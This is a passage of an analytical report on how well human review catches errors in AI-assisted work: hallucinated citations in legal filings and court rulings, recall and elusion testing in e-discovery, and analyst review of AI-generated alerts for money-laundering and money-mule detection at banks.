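Wingate (2025), a judge in Mississippi, gave a similar account of a temporary restraining order issued on 20 July. A law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft it from public court documents, and the court posted an early draft that had not been through the usual review. The court replaced the order on 23 July, after the defendants asked for a correction. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the errors in the two rulings included misquoted state law and references to people who did not appear in the case.

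R Street Institute, an American think tank, blames automation bias for both rulings. That may explain why the intern and the clerk put AI output into their drafts. But if the judges' accounts are right, nobody reviewed either ruling before its release, so the rulings do not show whether the normal review would have caught the errors. Neither judge explained how a ruling could be released without that review.

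These are also the judges' own accounts, and filing the wrong draft is a convenient explanation for an embarrassing document. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who gave a court that explanation for fabricated quotations. The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility found that the errors came from his undisclosed use of an AI platform. Neals and Wingate did disclose the use of AI in their letters, and nothing in the public record described here contradicts their accounts.

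### Skipped checks and failed checks

The table separates the checks that people skipped from those that seem to have taken place.

| Document | Skipped | Done, but errors remained | Who found the errors | Time until found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan & Cromwell motion | Verification required by AI policy | General citation review, apparently | Opposing lawyers | Within 7 days |
| *Leiske* brief | Signing lawyer's own verification | Check by junior attorney and paralegal | Opposing lawyers | 5 days |
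| *Leiske* correction | Unclear | The correction itself | Opposing lawyers | Same day |
| *Withers* filings | Citation checks by all four lawyers | None | Judge | Within 5 weeks |
| New Jersey opinion | Usual review in chambers | None | Defendant's lawyer | 22 days |
| Mississippi order | Usual review in chambers | None | Defendants | Within 3 days |

Skipped checks and checks that miss errors need different remedies. An office can prevent skipped checks by blocking a filing until somebody has looked up every citation. That will not help much if the people doing the check miss false quotations and misstated holdings. *Withers* is evidence that a written policy may go unenforced, but it does not show how many errors lawyers catch when they follow one.

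In every row, somebody outside the responsible office found the errors. Cases that become public are, almost by definition, ones where internal review failed or did not happen, so they don't show that it never works. If a junior lawyer at Sullivan & Cromwell had caught the errors on 8 April, there would have been no letter to the judge and nobody outside the firm would have known.

The opponents in these cases also had a strong incentive to read closely, and several found the errors within days. This suggests that a determined check before filing could have found many of the same errors. But opponents can't be relied on to notice errors, because *Withers* shows that they may miss them and some proceedings have no active opponent.

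### How many cases are known?

The most widely cited count of these cases comes from Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist who teaches at HEC Paris. He started his public database in April 2025 because he had found little data on how common hallucinations were in legal work. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels the details.

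Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts legal decisions rather than errors or filings. It includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is generally not enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgement call. He does not try to cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court papers.

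Other trackers count cases differently. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, so the totals are not directly comparable.

Most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The total therefore greatly overstates the number of known failures by lawyers. It also can't show whether lawyers check better than those who represent themselves, because that would require knowing how many AI-assisted documents each group files.

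The split by country is also hard to interpret. Vaquill (2026) reports that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed in early October, or 68%, were in the United States. But Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information there is more accessible, so American lawyers may not be any more careless than others.

The number of cases Charlotin logged fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 in the fourth quarter by the time of Robert's article. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. He also thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered", and doesn't regard hallucinations as a major problem.

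The fall may be real, but the recent figures are provisional. In April, Global Legal Post reported the database's total as 1,334. The total has since grown by 1,000, but the cases logged for the second, third and fourth quarters add up to only 928. So at least some of the additions are probably older cases that Charlotin found late, and the recent quarters may grow in the same way. Courts can also be slow to rule. In *Withers*, the sanctions order came seven months after the first filing that cited invented cases.

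Even a confirmed fall in reported cases would not show that people had become better reviewers. The tools may be making fewer errors, judges may have become less likely to write about the problem, or the remaining errors may be harder to notice.

### What the count leaves out

To turn the count into a failure rate, a researcher would need to know how many court documents people prepare with AI. There are some partial estimates. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Brinsa describes a Stanford study of 127,518 complaints from four county courts in California and Oklahoma. In Santa Clara County, the estimated share of lawyers' complaints with signs of AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026.

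These estimates depend heavily on how the detector is set up. In one sample from Santa Clara, changing a single threshold raised the share of complaints flagged as AI-written from about 10% to about 98%. The Stanford researchers improved their estimates by calibrating them with documented hallucination cases, but complaints are a poor substitute for briefs because they usually cite fewer cases. If AI use is rising this fast while hallucination cases are falling, there are probably fewer known failures per AI-assisted document.

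The count also leaves out every error that a reviewer removed before filing, so it can't show what share of errors reviewers catch. The same is true of the hallucinations left in the law students' finished work.

Errors that nobody notices are also missing, as are those that never lead to a decision. An opponent may spot a fake citation and decide it isn't worth raising, or a judge may ignore it and rule on other grounds. Invented citations are also much easier to prove than misstatements of real cases, which a lawyer may be able to defend.

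This probably helps explain why fabricated citations are the most common type of incident in Charlotin's data up to December 2025, as analysed in Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). Misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. The ranking reflects what courts noticed and wrote about, so it may understate how often AI tools make the other kinds of error. A brief that leaves out the controlling precedent would not normally qualify for the database, because a missing case is not hallucinated content.

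When lawyers have been caught filing AI errors, checks of their other work often find more. After the judge's order in *Withers*, the local lawyer on Withers's side had every citation in his filings checked. The check found misrepresentations of law in several other filings, including a fake quotation, and one of the invented cases also appeared in another document. The defendants in *Leiske* found similar problems in the plaintiffs' earlier papers on summary judgment. In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, another Mississippi case, Charlotin notes that the court identified five other cases in which the same firm or attorney had admitted misusing AI.

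Lawyers who have been caught once are presumably worse than average at checking, so these results can't be applied to the whole profession. An unbiased estimate would require checking a random sample of filings, including those that no opponent or judge has questioned.

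## How well does review work in e-discovery, where it is routinely measured?

E-discovery is the part of litigation in which each side must search its own emails and files for evidence to hand over to the other. Lawyers already check random samples of this work, even when nobody has questioned it. By sampling the documents it left out, each side can estimate how much it missed. In the best-known study of this kind, human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents, depending on the request. But these figures all depend on someone's judgement of what is relevant, and experts often disagree about that.

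### How technology-assisted review works

In an American lawsuit, one side might ask the other for every document about the destruction of company records. Lawyers call the documents covered by the request "responsive" or "relevant". Finding them is expensive. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites a case in which handling 322,524 documents cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each.

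Technology-assisted review (TAR) reduces the amount of reading. Ahmadia and two of the other four writers work for Relativity, which sells review software, but the process they describe is a common one:

1. Lawyers read some of the documents and code each one as relevant or not relevant.
2. Software learns from these decisions and ranks the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant.
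3. The lawyers read down the ranking and stop when relevant documents become rare. The unread documents go into a discard pile.
4. A qualified reviewer codes a random sample, taken from the discard pile or from the whole collection, to estimate how much the process missed.
5. The legal team records its method and results in case the other side challenges them.

Older systems stop learning before the main review begins. Newer ones keep learning from each decision and update the ranking as the lawyers work.

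Ahmadia and colleagues say that the level of recall at which a review should stop depends on what is at stake and what further searching would cost, and that many people wrongly treat 75% or 80% as the threshold.

They also recommend that the person coding the sample not know how the process classified each document, which could bias their answer. Afterwards, the person can review the disagreements and change their decisions, as long as they log each change. The log matters because this second look can reintroduce automation bias. If most of the changes move towards the software's answer, the final recall figure may be too high.

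Lawyers mainly run these tests when software has done part of the work. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, review done entirely by people also needs testing but is rarely tested.

### How often do human reviewers agree?

In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron published an experiment in which skilled paralegals used keyword searches to find documents for a lawsuit. The paralegals searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) describes this experiment and several later studies of how consistently people judge relevance.

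Those later studies measure agreement by overlap, which is the number of documents both reviewers mark relevant divided by the number at least one of them marks relevant. If one reviewer marks four documents relevant, another marks three, and two of these are the same, the overlap is two out of five, or 40%.

Ellen Voorhees found overlaps of 42% to 49% between professional information specialists who judged the same documents. Legal reviewers overlapped less in a 2010 study by Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot. Two professional teams coded 5,000 of the documents that Verizon had reviewed for the US Department of Justice during the merger with MCI. The two teams' overlap was 28%, and each team's overlap with the original review was about 16%.

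These figures can make reviewers look less consistent than they are, because overlap excludes the documents that both reviewers reject. The two teams agreed on about 70% of the 5,000 documents, but they both judged most of those irrelevant. Both teams called roughly 580 documents relevant, and they disagreed about 1,487.

Even a single reviewer can disagree with their own earlier decisions. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports overlaps of 60% to 81% between decisions a state archivist made about the same records at different times.

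### The study that made the case for software

Grossman and Cormack's 2011 study provided the founding evidence for technology-assisted review. It used data from the Text Retrieval Conference, a research programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which teams test search methods on the same documents. The 2009 collection contained 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and the organisers wrote seven mock document requests.

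A senior lawyer decided what counted as relevant to each request and wrote guidelines. To grade the teams, the organisers had law students or professional reviewers code a sample of about 7,000 documents per request. Teams could appeal against these codes, and the senior lawyer's ruling was final.

Grossman and Cormack also graded the reviewers. They compared the reviewers' original codes with the final answers and estimated how the reviewers would have done if they had read the whole collection. They then compared these estimates with five results from two teams that used software. The University of Waterloo, where Cormack works, produced four, and the search company H5 produced the one on document destruction.

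| Subject of request | Recall with software | Recall of manual review | Precision with software | Precision of manual review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 78% | 76% | 91% | 5% |
| Deals under an accounting standard | 67% | 80% | 88% | 27% |
| Financial forecasts | 87% | 25% | 69% | 13% |
| Destruction of documents | 76% | 37% | 84% | 26% |
| Football and gambling | 76% | 79% | 91% | 89% |
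| Average | 77% | 59% | 85% | 32% |

The difference in average precision is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in average recall isn't statistically significant because it comes almost entirely from two of the five requests. The teams using software matched or beat the estimated results of a full manual review while reading an average of 1.9% of the collection.

Somebody at Waterloo read every document the team submitted, spending about three seconds on each in one phase. The study therefore compares people who read a small selection chosen with software against people who read everything.

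Grossman and Cormack also looked at 211 relevant documents that the professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests. They judged that 65% were plain mistakes, such as rejecting a message about fantasy football dues when the request named fantasy football. Another 31% came from misreading the guidelines, and only 4% were debatable. Reviewers therefore disagree partly because they make mistakes, and not only because reasonable people read a request differently, although Grossman and Cormack had an interest in this result.

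The study has other weaknesses. Eleven teams took part in 2009, and Grossman and Cormack chose the two they thought most likely to beat manual review, so their results show that software can do better, as the title says, but not that it usually does. No one reviewed the whole collection by hand, and each document in the sample stood for about 120 others on average. A few irrelevant documents coded as relevant could therefore greatly lower the estimated precision, which may help explain the 5% in the first row.

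Courts have sometimes dropped these qualifications. In a 2014 order citing Grossman and Cormack, a federal magistrate judge in Nevada wrote that studies show predictive coding, another name for TAR, to be "far more accurate than human review".

### Whose judgement counts as right?

To calculate recall, somebody has to decide which documents are truly relevant. Changing that person can change the result more than changing the reviewers does. In the Verizon study, one team had 77% recall and 61% precision when a senior lawyer settled its disagreements with the other team. Measured against the company's original review, the same decisions had 49% recall and 20% precision.

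Voorhees concluded from the disagreements in her data that search systems could in practice reach at most about 65% recall with 65% precision, because people agree with one another only about that well. All five results in the 2011 study exceeded that limit. One likely reason is that the teams could consult the senior lawyer whose opinion would decide their score, and so learn what that lawyer considered relevant. The manual reviewers had the same lawyer's written guidelines, which were more detailed than the instructions given to the teams.

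A score against one expert is therefore best read as agreement with that expert. It can still help compare two methods on the same task. In the Verizon study, one team had higher recall and the other had higher precision under every standard the researchers used. Comparing recall figures from different cases is much riskier, because different experts applied different ideas of relevance.

TAR has proved less effective at finding privileged documents, such as confidential advice from a lawyer, than at finding relevant ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026). It also reports that many lawyers still check for privilege one document at a time.

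### A worked elusion test

An elusion test estimates how many relevant documents are in the discard pile. Suppose a review has found 20,000 relevant documents and discarded 900,000. A lawyer reads a random sample of 1,500 discarded documents and finds that six are relevant. (These figures are invented.)

elusion rate = 6 ÷ 1,500 = 0.4%

estimated misses = 0.4% × 900,000 = 3,600

estimated recall = 20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 3,600) ≈ 85%

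Another random sample could easily have contained three or ten instead of six. The 95% interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.15% to 0.87%, which means between 1,300 and 7,800 missed documents. Recall is therefore between roughly 72% and 94%.

This interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the lawyer coded all 1,500 documents correctly and that the 20,000 documents found are all relevant. If the lawyer overlooked one in three relevant documents, the sample probably contained nine of them. The estimate would then rise to 5,400 misses, and recall would fall to 79%. A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not correct for the lawyer's mistakes.

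An elusion rate of 0.4% also doesn't mean that recall is 99.6%, since most of the discarded documents were never relevant. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, 5% of the discarded documents are relevant but recall is only 55%, because the discard pile is nine times the size of the selected set.

To estimate recall to within five percentage points, a sample needs about 385 relevant documents. Lawyers often mistakenly say that 385 documents in total are enough. If 2% of the collection is relevant, the random sample must contain more than 19,000 documents. Many legal teams will reasonably accept a wider interval instead.

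### Generative AI as the reviewer

With generative AI, lawyers write instructions describing what is relevant, and a language model applies them to each document. The model gives a decision, a reason and quotations from the document. *Beyond the Bar*, a study from Relativity and the consultancy Redgrave Data, was the first to test this approach in a live case, using GPT-4.

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend refining the instructions on a small set of documents, then testing them on about 1,000 randomly chosen documents before using them on the rest. The person who writes the instructions shouldn't see the test documents or code them. If the instructions, the model or the documents change much, the team may need to test again. Ahmadia and colleagues also warn that the reasons the model gives may not reflect how it reached its answer and may make reviewers rely on it too much, so reading them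 cannot replace sampling.

Recent studies differ in whose decisions they treat as correct. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues compared the decisions of Relativity's tool, aiR for Review, with those of human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a company's earlier legal matter. The tool had 89% recall and 85% precision on relevance, but its results were more mixed in sorting documents by issue. These figures measure how closely the tool matched the human reviewers, so they can't show that it did better than them.

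Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a larger study by the law firm Redgrave in June 2026. The firm reviewed 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt twice, once with aiR and once with an older Relativity ranking tool and 24 human reviewers. An independent expert then coded a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant ones. aiR had found 88% of them and the human team 64%, a difference of 17 documents.

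The AI also flagged more documents that the expert considered irrelevant. Its precision was 29%, compared with 39% for the human team. In the sample, that works out at about 160 false alarms from the AI and 73 from the team.

The companies involved presented the study as a success. Robert Keeling, who led it, called it independent in *Results Are In*, a post on Relativity's blog. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) says the study validates aiR as a defensible alternative. Cimplifi is a service provider that supported the study and describes itself as a neutral participant.

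Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and concluded that the headline comparison was unfair. A document counted as found by the older process only if the ranking tool selected it and a human reviewer then agreed it was relevant, whereas the AI's selections counted without human approval. The table shows recall when both tools are treated the same way.

| Who makes the final decision | aiR | Older ranking tool |
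|---|---|---|
| The software | 88% | 97% |
| Human reviewers | 60% | 64% |

The older tool's 97% recall is less impressive than it looks, because the tool put forward 34,409 of the 45,004 documents for reading. A party relying on it alone would hand over about three-quarters of the collection, whereas the AI flagged less than a quarter. A tool that selects nearly everything will always have high recall, so it is hard to conclude from this row that the older tool was as good as the AI.

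In the two rows, the AI's recall fell from 88% to 60% when people had to approve its selections. The reviewers were meant to catch the AI's false alarms, but they also rejected many documents that the expert would have handed over.

Whether the reviewers were wrong depends on how much weight the expert's opinion deserves. The reviewers rejected 34% of the documents the expert called relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the reviewers called relevant. Cormack and Grossman attribute most of the gap to these different ideas of relevance and argue that both sides could be reasonable. In their analysis, aiR and manual review were about equally effective.

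They also have an interest in the outcome, since they developed a competing method. They report that a version of it matched the AI after training on 2,000 of the human reviewers' decisions. Its overlap with the expert was slightly higher than the reviewers' own, at 36% compared with 32%, but the sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the difference could be chance.

These results all come from one set of documents, one expert and one set of instructions, which Redgrave has kept confidential. The opioid lawsuits also received heavy press coverage, so the model may have been trained on more information about them than about an ordinary dispute.

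### What have courts required?

In 2012 Judge Andrew Peck became the first judge to approve technology-assisted review (TAR), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. He relied partly on the quality checks that the party using it planned to make. Later courts have asked for measurements more directly. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2024 order in litigation against Uber that required disclosure of recall but set no minimum.

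The first federal ruling to accept generative AI's decisions on document relevance as final came on 30 June 2026, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a lawsuit over the price of LinkedIn's Premium subscriptions. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, LinkedIn planned to use aiR, Relativity's generative AI tool, to decide which of 204,444 documents were relevant. People would check only samples from each category of decision.

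Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the plaintiffs' request for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, error rates and number of human reviewers. The parties' agreed procedure required them to disclose that they were using TAR, and LinkedIn had done so. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery* (2026) quotes her as rejecting an audit because the plaintiffs had made no "specific showing of why LinkedIn's production is deficient".

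Only LinkedIn has the discard pile, so only LinkedIn can run an elusion test on it. The plaintiffs have to point to a gap in the documents they received before they can see the test results, which would be the best evidence of a gap.

An elusion test on the 204,444 documents would also miss some errors. LinkedIn had already used 25 keyword searches to narrow down the files of 19 people, and documents that matched none of the searches never reached the AI. The judge accepted this because running the AI on everything would have meant processing several terabytes of data, but she told the parties to discuss the search terms. Blair and Maron's experiment is a good reason to sample the documents that such searches exclude.

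The ruling does not bind other courts, and the plaintiffs never challenged the plan to let AI make the final decisions. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) argues that the process around the tool, including sampling and validation, made LinkedIn's use of it defensible. But the court knew only that LinkedIn planned to take samples, and it did not require the company to disclose the results. DLA Piper (2026), the law firm where Peck now works, still treats elusion, precision and recall as important parts of a defensible review.

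Other courts have given people a larger role. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes a 2025 decision that let Uber inspect samples of the plaintiffs' social media posts and see which ones the plaintiffs had marked as relevant. The court reasoned that relevance can be subjective, so the other side should be able to dispute those decisions. In the UK, the Competition Appeal Tribunal declined in December 2025 to require or forbid AI in *Gormsen v. Meta*. ComplexDiscovery reports that the tribunal found the technology acceptable where it assists human review under rigorous checks.

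### Why measurement works here

A collection of emails is fixed before the review starts, so the documents a reviewer misses are still there to be found. The basic question about each document has a yes-or-no answer, and checking a random sample lets people estimate the answers for the rest. A brief's missing precedents can't be measured this way, because there is no set of rejected documents to search.

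The legal standard also suits measurement. American rules require a reasonable search, in proportion to the needs of the case, so a party can miss 15% of the relevant documents and still have done its duty. The same error rate would not excuse a lawyer whose brief cites 20 cases, three of them invented.

### Could lawyers sample AI drafts in the same way?

Williams argues that "statistical methods do not apply" to a generated document because it is "a particular writing, not a sample from a space of writings". On this view, judging one document provides no information about the next.

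Sampling measures accuracy across a group of decisions, but it can't show whether any one of them is correct. Even if a tool invents only 1% of its citations on average, a lawyer still has to check whether any in a particular brief are invented. Likewise, in e-discovery, 85% recall doesn't show whether a particular discarded email is relevant.

Many law offices produce groups of similar documents. If a firm uses one tool and one template to draft 2,000 debt collection letters in three months, the letters form a fixed collection, like Enron's emails, and anyone with the client's file can check the amounts and dates. The contract summaries in Opinion 512 are another example, and a bank could sample its closed alerts. Worledge and colleagues' audit of default judgments worked in much the same way.

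If the firm keeps both the AI's draft and the version it sends, sampling could also measure how well the reviewers catch errors, which it seldom does in e-discovery. In another invented example, an independent lawyer checks 200 of the letters and finds that 20 drafts contained one error each. The firm's reviewers had corrected 16 of these errors, and the other four had gone out to debtors. The detection rate is 80%, and about 2% of the letters contain an error the reviewers missed. The 95% interval for that 2% runs from about 0.5% to 5%, or between 10 and 100 of the 2,000 letters.

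The method gets weaker as the documents become less alike. A firm's appeal briefs differ in subject, court and difficulty, so an average error rate for all of them may describe none of them well. The firm could sample individual citations instead, since each one poses much the same question. But errors tend to cluster in the same brief, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests. Statisticians adjust for this with a formula:

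effective sample size = citations checked ÷ (1 + (citations per brief − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how strongly errors cluster within a brief. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if each brief's citations are either all right or all wrong. If a firm checks 20 citations in each of 15 briefs and the correlation is 0.1, those 300 citations provide only as much information as about 103 independent ones. Checking one citation from each of 300 briefs would be much more informative but take longer.

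Omissions are harder to sample because the independent lawyer would have to research each sampled brief from scratch, without seeing the draft. Doing this for every brief would cost too much, but a few dozen a year may be affordable.

A new version of the model could make any of these estimates out of date, and a more accurate tool would make it harder to measure how well reviewers catch errors. Even with 20 errors in the sample of letters, the 95% interval for the 80% detection rate runs from 56% to 94%. If the tool made a tenth as many errors, the same 200 letters would contain about two, which is too few to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one.

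## What is known about human review of AI in compliance work?

Mistakes are harder to identify in bank alert review than in legal document review, where a lawyer can usually tell whether a discarded email was relevant by rereading it. A bank analyst who reopens a dismissed alert often can't tell whether the customer was laundering money, and the bank may never find out. Most published figures on alert review therefore count alerts and reports rather than mistakes. A search found no study that gave bank analysts alerts with known answers and measured how many they got right, with or without AI.

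### From alert to report

Suppose a student's account receives payments from eleven people in a week, and most of the money goes abroad the same day. The student may be booking a holiday for friends, or may be a money mule, someone whose account criminals use to move stolen money. The bank's monitoring software raises an alert, and somebody has to decide which explanation is more likely.

Redhead (2021), in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, interviewed 63 people in banking, regulation, law enforcement and related fields. The largest institutions review alerts at three levels:

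1. First-level analysts close the obvious false alarms and pass on the rest.
2. A second team checks whether there are grounds for concern, and can also close the alert.
3. Senior investigators examine what remains. They can close the case, ask colleagues to review the customer, or recommend that the bank file a suspicious activity report.

The first two levels have the most staff. They are often new graduates in other countries, and they work mainly with the bank's own customer records and the internet. Third-level investigators have more data and better tools, so the people who can close an alert earliest tend to know the least about it.

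Banks also check the monitoring software from time to time. In below-the-line testing, they look at activity just under the alert threshold to see whether the threshold is too high.

AI can take part at every stage.

| Stage | What AI can do | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Score customers for risk | Only the customers above a threshold |
| First review | Rank alerts by their resemblance to past ones, and close some | A ranked queue, without the closed alerts |
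| Second review | Gather evidence and recommend dismissing, monitoring or escalating | A recommendation with reasons and cited evidence |
| Write-up and decision to report | Describe the warning signs in plain language | Text to check, edit or copy into the case file |
| Later check | Test alert thresholds against past decisions | Estimates of how useful the alerts would be at each setting |

Redhead found that some banks were already using software to rank and close alerts. The prototype by Torres and colleagues produced the recommendation in the table. An analyst can disagree with a recommendation, but not when software closes an alert before it reaches the queue.

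The workload gives banks a strong reason to automate. A former investigator told Redhead that first-level work was "like drinking from a fire hose" and that managers focused on volume. Redhead reports that the work often becomes routine, that analysts grow less sensitive to risk over time and that many leave. Banks in an industry survey spent an average of 21.41 hours on each suspicious activity report, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. FinCEN, the US Treasury agency that receives the reports, had estimated 1.98 hours. Financial institutions filed 4.7 million of these reports in the 2024 fiscal year, according to ABA Banking Journal.

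These accounts suggest that first-level analysts miss things, but they don't show how often. According to Redhead, Singapore's regulator has found examples of weak investigation, but these don't give an error rate either.

### Are 95% of alerts false?

People in the industry often say that about 95% of alerts are false alarms. Redhead gives a range of 70% to 95%. The best primary data come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large American banks by their trade group, the Bank Policy Institute. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one report for every 25 alerts.

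There were about 4 reports for every 100 alerts, but the share of false alarms may be lower than 96%. Some of the alerts that analysts closed may have involved real crimes that they failed to recognise. One report can also cover several alerts, in which case more than 4% of alerts contributed to a report.

Some reported alerts are errors too, because a report records a suspicion and not a proven crime. Redhead describes banks that report defensively under pressure from regulators, because missing a criminal would hurt them more than filing an unnecessary report. The survey supports only the narrower claim that large American banks reported few of their alerts in 2017. It is also old, though the share of alerts that lead to reports may not change quickly. EY (2018) found no improvement in that share since 2014 at the banks it surveyed.

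True matches are far rarer in sanctions screening, where software compares names with lists of people and organisations that banks must not deal with. The banks in the survey reported a median true-match rate of 0.00004%, or four in ten million. It is unclear from the wording whether this is a share of everything they screened or only of the possible matches.

Analysts can establish whether a match is true much more easily here, because they can often compare the customer's date of birth or address with the listed person's. A bank could therefore measure how well its analysts, or its AI, recognise true matches. But there would be too few true matches in the queue for a test, so the bank would have to add known ones, as experimenters do with seeded errors.

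### An AI system in live use

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the authors' employer, the Singapore bank OCBC, uses to find money mules. A classifier, a program that learns from past cases, uses about 280 facts about a customer to estimate how likely they are to be a mule. A second program identifies the ten facts that most influenced the estimate. A language model then turns these into a short list of warning signs with reasons, which the analyst reads with the alert.

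Three full-time analysts used the system for a month. They confirmed 89% of its alerts as money mules, compared with 61% of alerts from the bank's old rules. Alerts also rose from 211 to 302 a month, which implies that confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to about 269. The paper also mentions 100 reviews a week for four weeks, which would make 400 alerts rather than 302, but the confirmation rate is the same. The improvement is too large to be due to chance, and is good evidence that the analysts spent a smaller share of their time on alerts they then dismissed.

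The study doesn't show how many money mules the bank missed. The classifier scored between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, and the analysts had time to review about 100 of them. In tests on earlier data, the classifier's recall was 82%, but the researchers could calculate this only for cases that people had reviewed. If, hypothetically, 0.5% of the unreviewed cases involved mules, the bank would be missing about 100 to 150 a week, more than the analysts were finding.

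The trial also didn't measure how often the analysts were right. The 89% is the share of alerts on which they agreed with the AI, which could reflect either careful checking or too much trust in the AI. The analysts could see the AI's list of warning signs, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this text may influence their judgement. A stronger test would remove the text from some alerts, mix in customers with low scores and ask analysts to judge them all without knowing which were which. The analysts said the text made triage less demanding, but the paper does not report how much time they saved.

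The researchers also had evaluators score the explanations that three models wrote for 20 alerts. The evaluators used a five-point scale and did not know which model had written each explanation. GPT-OSS-120B, the model that OCBC chose, scored 4.20 for factual accuracy but only 2.90 for completeness. The most common mistakes across the models were exaggerating how much a fact had influenced the estimate, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misreading the ratio of money coming in to money going out.

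All 20 alerts involved confirmed mules, so the scores don't show how the text reads when the customer is innocent. The model is instructed to give warning signs, reasons and references to the evidence. An analyst looking at the student's account might read three warning signs and nothing that supports the holiday explanation.

The prototype by Torres and colleagues lists evidence for and against its recommendation. It also changes a key fact, for example by removing a link to a high-risk account, and checks whether the recommendation changes as it should. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.98 for valid citations, 0.88 for whether the evidence supported its claims, and 0.62 (F1) for choosing which alerts to escalate.

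These scores come from synthetic data. Simulators can plant known laundering patterns among invented payments, so researchers can count the patterns a system misses, which was impossible in the OCBC trial. But the synthetic data contains only the kinds of laundering that the simulators' designers thought of.

Software companies usually advertise fewer false alarms and faster decisions. For example, Sayari's *Alert Adjudication and AMLA* claims a 70% reduction in false positives and a fall in the time to resolve an alert from 20 hours to under two minutes. Some of Redhead's interviewees, including vendors, thought machine learning could cut false-positive rates by 40% to 50%. Neither false-positive figure includes the real cases that a tool wrongly closes.

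### Why agreement with analysts proves little

Software that ranks alerts often learns from analysts' past decisions to report or close them. Testing it by counting how often it makes the same decision as an analyst can be misleading. If analysts report 4% of alerts, software that closes every alert will match their decisions 96% of the time.

A bank can avoid that problem by measuring agreement separately for reported and closed alerts, but it will still be treating the analysts' decisions as correct. If the analysts have always assumed that accounts like the student's belong to people booking holidays, the software will learn to treat them the same way, and its agreement score will rise.

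OCBC adds the analysts' confirmed decisions to the data used to retrain the classifier. The classifier's strongest predictor was the customer's age, with older customers more likely to trigger an alert. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older people may be more vulnerable to recruitment as mules. Alternatively, police and analysts may have looked at older customers more closely in the past. A high confirmation rate can't show which explanation is right.

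Banks get little independent feedback on suspected money laundering. Fraud victims tend to call their bank, but "launderers don't leave a calling card", as one investigator told Redhead. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, among banks that tracked this. The figure doesn't measure accuracy, because police can use a report without contacting the bank or ignore a correct one when they have other priorities.

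Other measures don't fill the gap:

- **Quality of the report:** Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* explains that people mostly judge reports when the bank files them, by whether the writing is clear and the necessary details are there. A polished AI draft could do well on this measure even if the suspicion were mistaken.
- **Examiners' grades:** Baer, in *Testimony of Greg Baer*, complained on the industry's behalf in 2018 that bank examiners focus on procedures and on counts of alerts and reports, and don't know about a bank's successes in helping the police.
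- **User surveys:** FinCEN advertises an "effectiveness" figure of 90%. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of financial surveillance, points out that this is the share of surveyed law enforcement officials who said they value the data.

ABA Banking Journal reports a figure that looks more like recall. Over two years, more than 87% of the investigations that the US tax authority's criminal branch recommended for prosecution had a related bank filing. But these filings include routine reports of large cash transactions, and some of the investigations may have started because of a filing. The figure also excludes criminals whom neither the banks nor the investigators noticed.

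Police orders to seize money provide a better, though incomplete, check because they don't depend entirely on the opinion of the analysts whose work a bank is testing. OCBC already uses these orders as training data. A bank could also review every customer who received one and count how many had an earlier alert that an analyst or an AI closed. The orders can arrive late, as Zhang and colleagues note, and they cover only the people the police found.

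### A clean sample can leave 70 wrong closures

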